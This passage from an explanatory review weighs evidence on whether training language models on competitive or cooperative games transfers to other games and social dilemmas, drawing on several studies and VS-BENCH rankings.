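Training on either competitive game alone improved cooperative play, but training on both made it slightly worse than no training. Yuan and colleagues take the tic-tac-toe result as evidence that skills transfer between kinds of game. They also say the model trained on both competitive games "naturally fails to acquire cooperative skills", but this does not explain why each game helped on its own. Differences between training runs might explain the discrepancy.

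Some of the improvement may also have little to do with cooperation. A model loses a game of Hanabi if its answer is too long, and the training penalized long answers. When the researchers removed this penalty from the tic-tac-toe training, the share of Mini Hanabi games lost this way rose from 10% to 20%, and the score fell from 2.02 to 1.53. Each model played with itself, so the scores don't show how well it would cooperate with a partner that has different habits.

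Yuan and colleagues also tested the models in a system where several agents work together on mathematics and science questions. The original model averaged 79.1%, compared with 80.3% after training on both competitive games and 82.2% after training on all three games. The researchers conclude that cooperative games are necessary for this kind of transfer, but the model trained only on Kuhn poker scored 81.5%, the same as the one trained only on Hanabi. One of the seven tests in the average, the AIME mathematics competition, has only 30 problems. Two more correct answers there account for about half of the gap between 80.3% and 82.2%.

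An earlier experiment compared zero-sum and cooperative training within a single game. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) had copies of GPT-3.5 negotiate over books, hats and balls. Each player's reward was its own points plus the other player's points multiplied by 1 (cooperative), 0 (selfish) or −1 (zero-sum). After each round of games, the researchers trained the model further on the conversations that earned above-average rewards.

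Cooperative training raised the model's average score with human partners from 4.6 to 11.6, and selfish training raised it from 0.8 to 4.9. Most of the improvement came from following the rules and reaching valid agreements, and the researchers saw no sign that the models had learned negotiation tactics. Zero-sum training did not improve results against GPT-4, although self-play has its strongest guarantees in zero-sum games. Those guarantees apply to methods such as no-regret learning, but not to the conversation-selection method used here.

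In preliminary tests, the zero-sum models also routinely failed to reach agreements with people. But refusing to agree can be good play in this version of the game, because no deal can benefit both players. Liao and colleagues did not test whether models trained on the zero-sum version could still cooperate when the reward changed.

### Does a disposition to compete transfer?

Zero-sum training could teach an agent to maximize either its own reward or its lead over its opponent. The rewards are consistent with both goals, because in a two-player zero-sum game a player's lead is always twice its own reward.

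The goals come apart in the Stag Hunt. With the payoffs used earlier, an agent that knows its partner will hunt stag has these options:

| The agent's choice | Its points | Its lead |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hare | 2 | 2 |

In a Stag Hunt, if the partner hunts stag, an agent that maximizes its own points will also hunt stag, while one that maximizes its lead over the partner will hunt hare and leave the partner with nothing. A single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma would not distinguish the two agents, because defecting brings both more points and a larger lead.

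None of the recent studies below trains a model on zero-sum games and then measures its cooperation in a social dilemma, so none answers the question directly. The closest is *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025), which used reinforcement learning to train several language models on social dilemmas, rewarding each agent only for its own score. The models often cooperated at first but became greedy in all three games tested, including a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the actions renamed A and B. Selfish rewards in a mixed-motive game can therefore make models less cooperative even without zero-sum training.

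Piche and colleagues restored cooperation with a method called Advantage Alignment, which considers how each action affects the other player. The method reinforces actions that help the other player when the agent has recently been doing better than expected, and discourages them when it has been doing worse. The resulting agents cooperated but punished greedy partners. Models can also be too cooperative. GPT-OSS-120B, which did not have this training, let greedy agents exploit it.

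*Coopshift* (2026) examines post-training in general, meaning the training a language model receives after it has learned to predict text. Its results across seven social dilemmas are mixed, and cooperation rose after one of the training stages. If a model became less cooperative after competitive training, researchers would therefore need to compare the effect with that of other kinds of training to know whether competition was the cause.

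Studies of how existing models behave also disagree:

- *CoopEval* (2026) found that recent models consistently defected in social dilemmas played only once. Some mechanisms that made cooperation worthwhile were much better than others at bringing it about.
- *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found a bias towards cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt.
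- *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that models tended to maximize the players' total payoff when the instructions said that a game had several rounds and was not zero-sum.

These results are compatible, since repetition can make cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish player. They show that a single cooperation rate is weak evidence of a model's disposition unless the reader also knows the rules and the prompt.

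The names of the actions can also affect whether a model cooperates. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on the Prisoner's Dilemma. When the actions were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", the larger models cooperated in nearly every game, even when the payoffs changed. When the actions were renamed "Circle" and "Square", all four models mixed the two inconsistently. A model that cooperates only when it sees the word "Cooperate" may be repeating what it has read about a famous game.

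A direct test would train some copies of one model on zero-sum games, some on cooperative games and some on an equal amount of material without other players. All the copies would then play unfamiliar social dilemmas with neutral action names, including a Stag Hunt with a reliable partner. If the copies trained on zero-sum games cooperated just as often as the rest, that would be evidence against a competitive disposition carrying over from zero-sum play, provided the experiment had enough training runs to detect a difference.

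### Do rankings transfer?

The image-and-text benchmark VS-BENCH allows a comparison of rankings because the same 15 models play all its games. Xu and colleagues measure how accurately a model recognizes what is on the screen, how often it predicts another player's next action, and how well it plays. The score for play is 0 for a random agent and 100 for the best reference agent. Averaging the published scores over the four competitive, three cooperative and three mixed-motive games gives these results for six of the models, all from 2025:

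| Model | Competitive | Cooperative | Mixed-motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 43 | 34 | 13 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32 | 19 | 15 |
| Doubao 1.5 Thinking Pro | 25 | 27 | 7 |
| UI-TARS 1.5 | 15 | −1 | 24 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6 | −2 | 10 |
| Average of all 15 | 9 | 5 | 6 |

The model o3 leads in both competitive and cooperative games. UI-TARS 1.5 ranks fifth in competitive games and first in mixed-motive games, but plays slightly worse than random in cooperative ones.

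Across all 15 models, the competitive ranking has a rank correlation of about 0.66 with the mixed-motive ranking and 0.52 with the cooperative one, on a scale from −1 for opposite orders to +1 for identical ones. Much of this agreement comes from the gap between a few strong models and many that hardly beat random play. Among the five models that did best in the competitive games, the correlation with the mixed-motive ranking is −0.3. Five models are too few to show that the order really reverses, but their competitive scores were a poor guide to which of them did best in mixed-motive games.

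All the models had plenty of room to improve. The 26 people who took the same tests averaged 62.7 across the ten games, while o3 averaged 31.4.

Limited cooperation seems to explain o3's low mixed-motive score better than weak prediction does. o3 predicted other players' next actions correctly 59% of the time in mixed-motive games and 39% in competitive ones, compared with about 27% for random guessing in both. In a coin-collecting dilemma, o3 collected coins well but acted in its own interest, while the weaker model InternVL3-78B was more inclined to cooperate and scored higher. In a game based on the Stag Hunt, o3 tended to eat apples alone, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B more often took the risk of fighting a monster with its partner.

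*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) finds a similar separation in models from different companies, which have become more alike in how they play competitive games but still differ in their willingness to cooperate. Some cooperate only while it benefits them, and others keep cooperating near the end of a repeated game, when the other player has little time left to retaliate. A competitive ranking would not show this difference.

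A model's rank in mixed-motive games can also depend on its instructions. When Xu and colleagues told o3 to act as a self-interested or a cooperative player, its behaviour and scores in the social dilemmas changed significantly.
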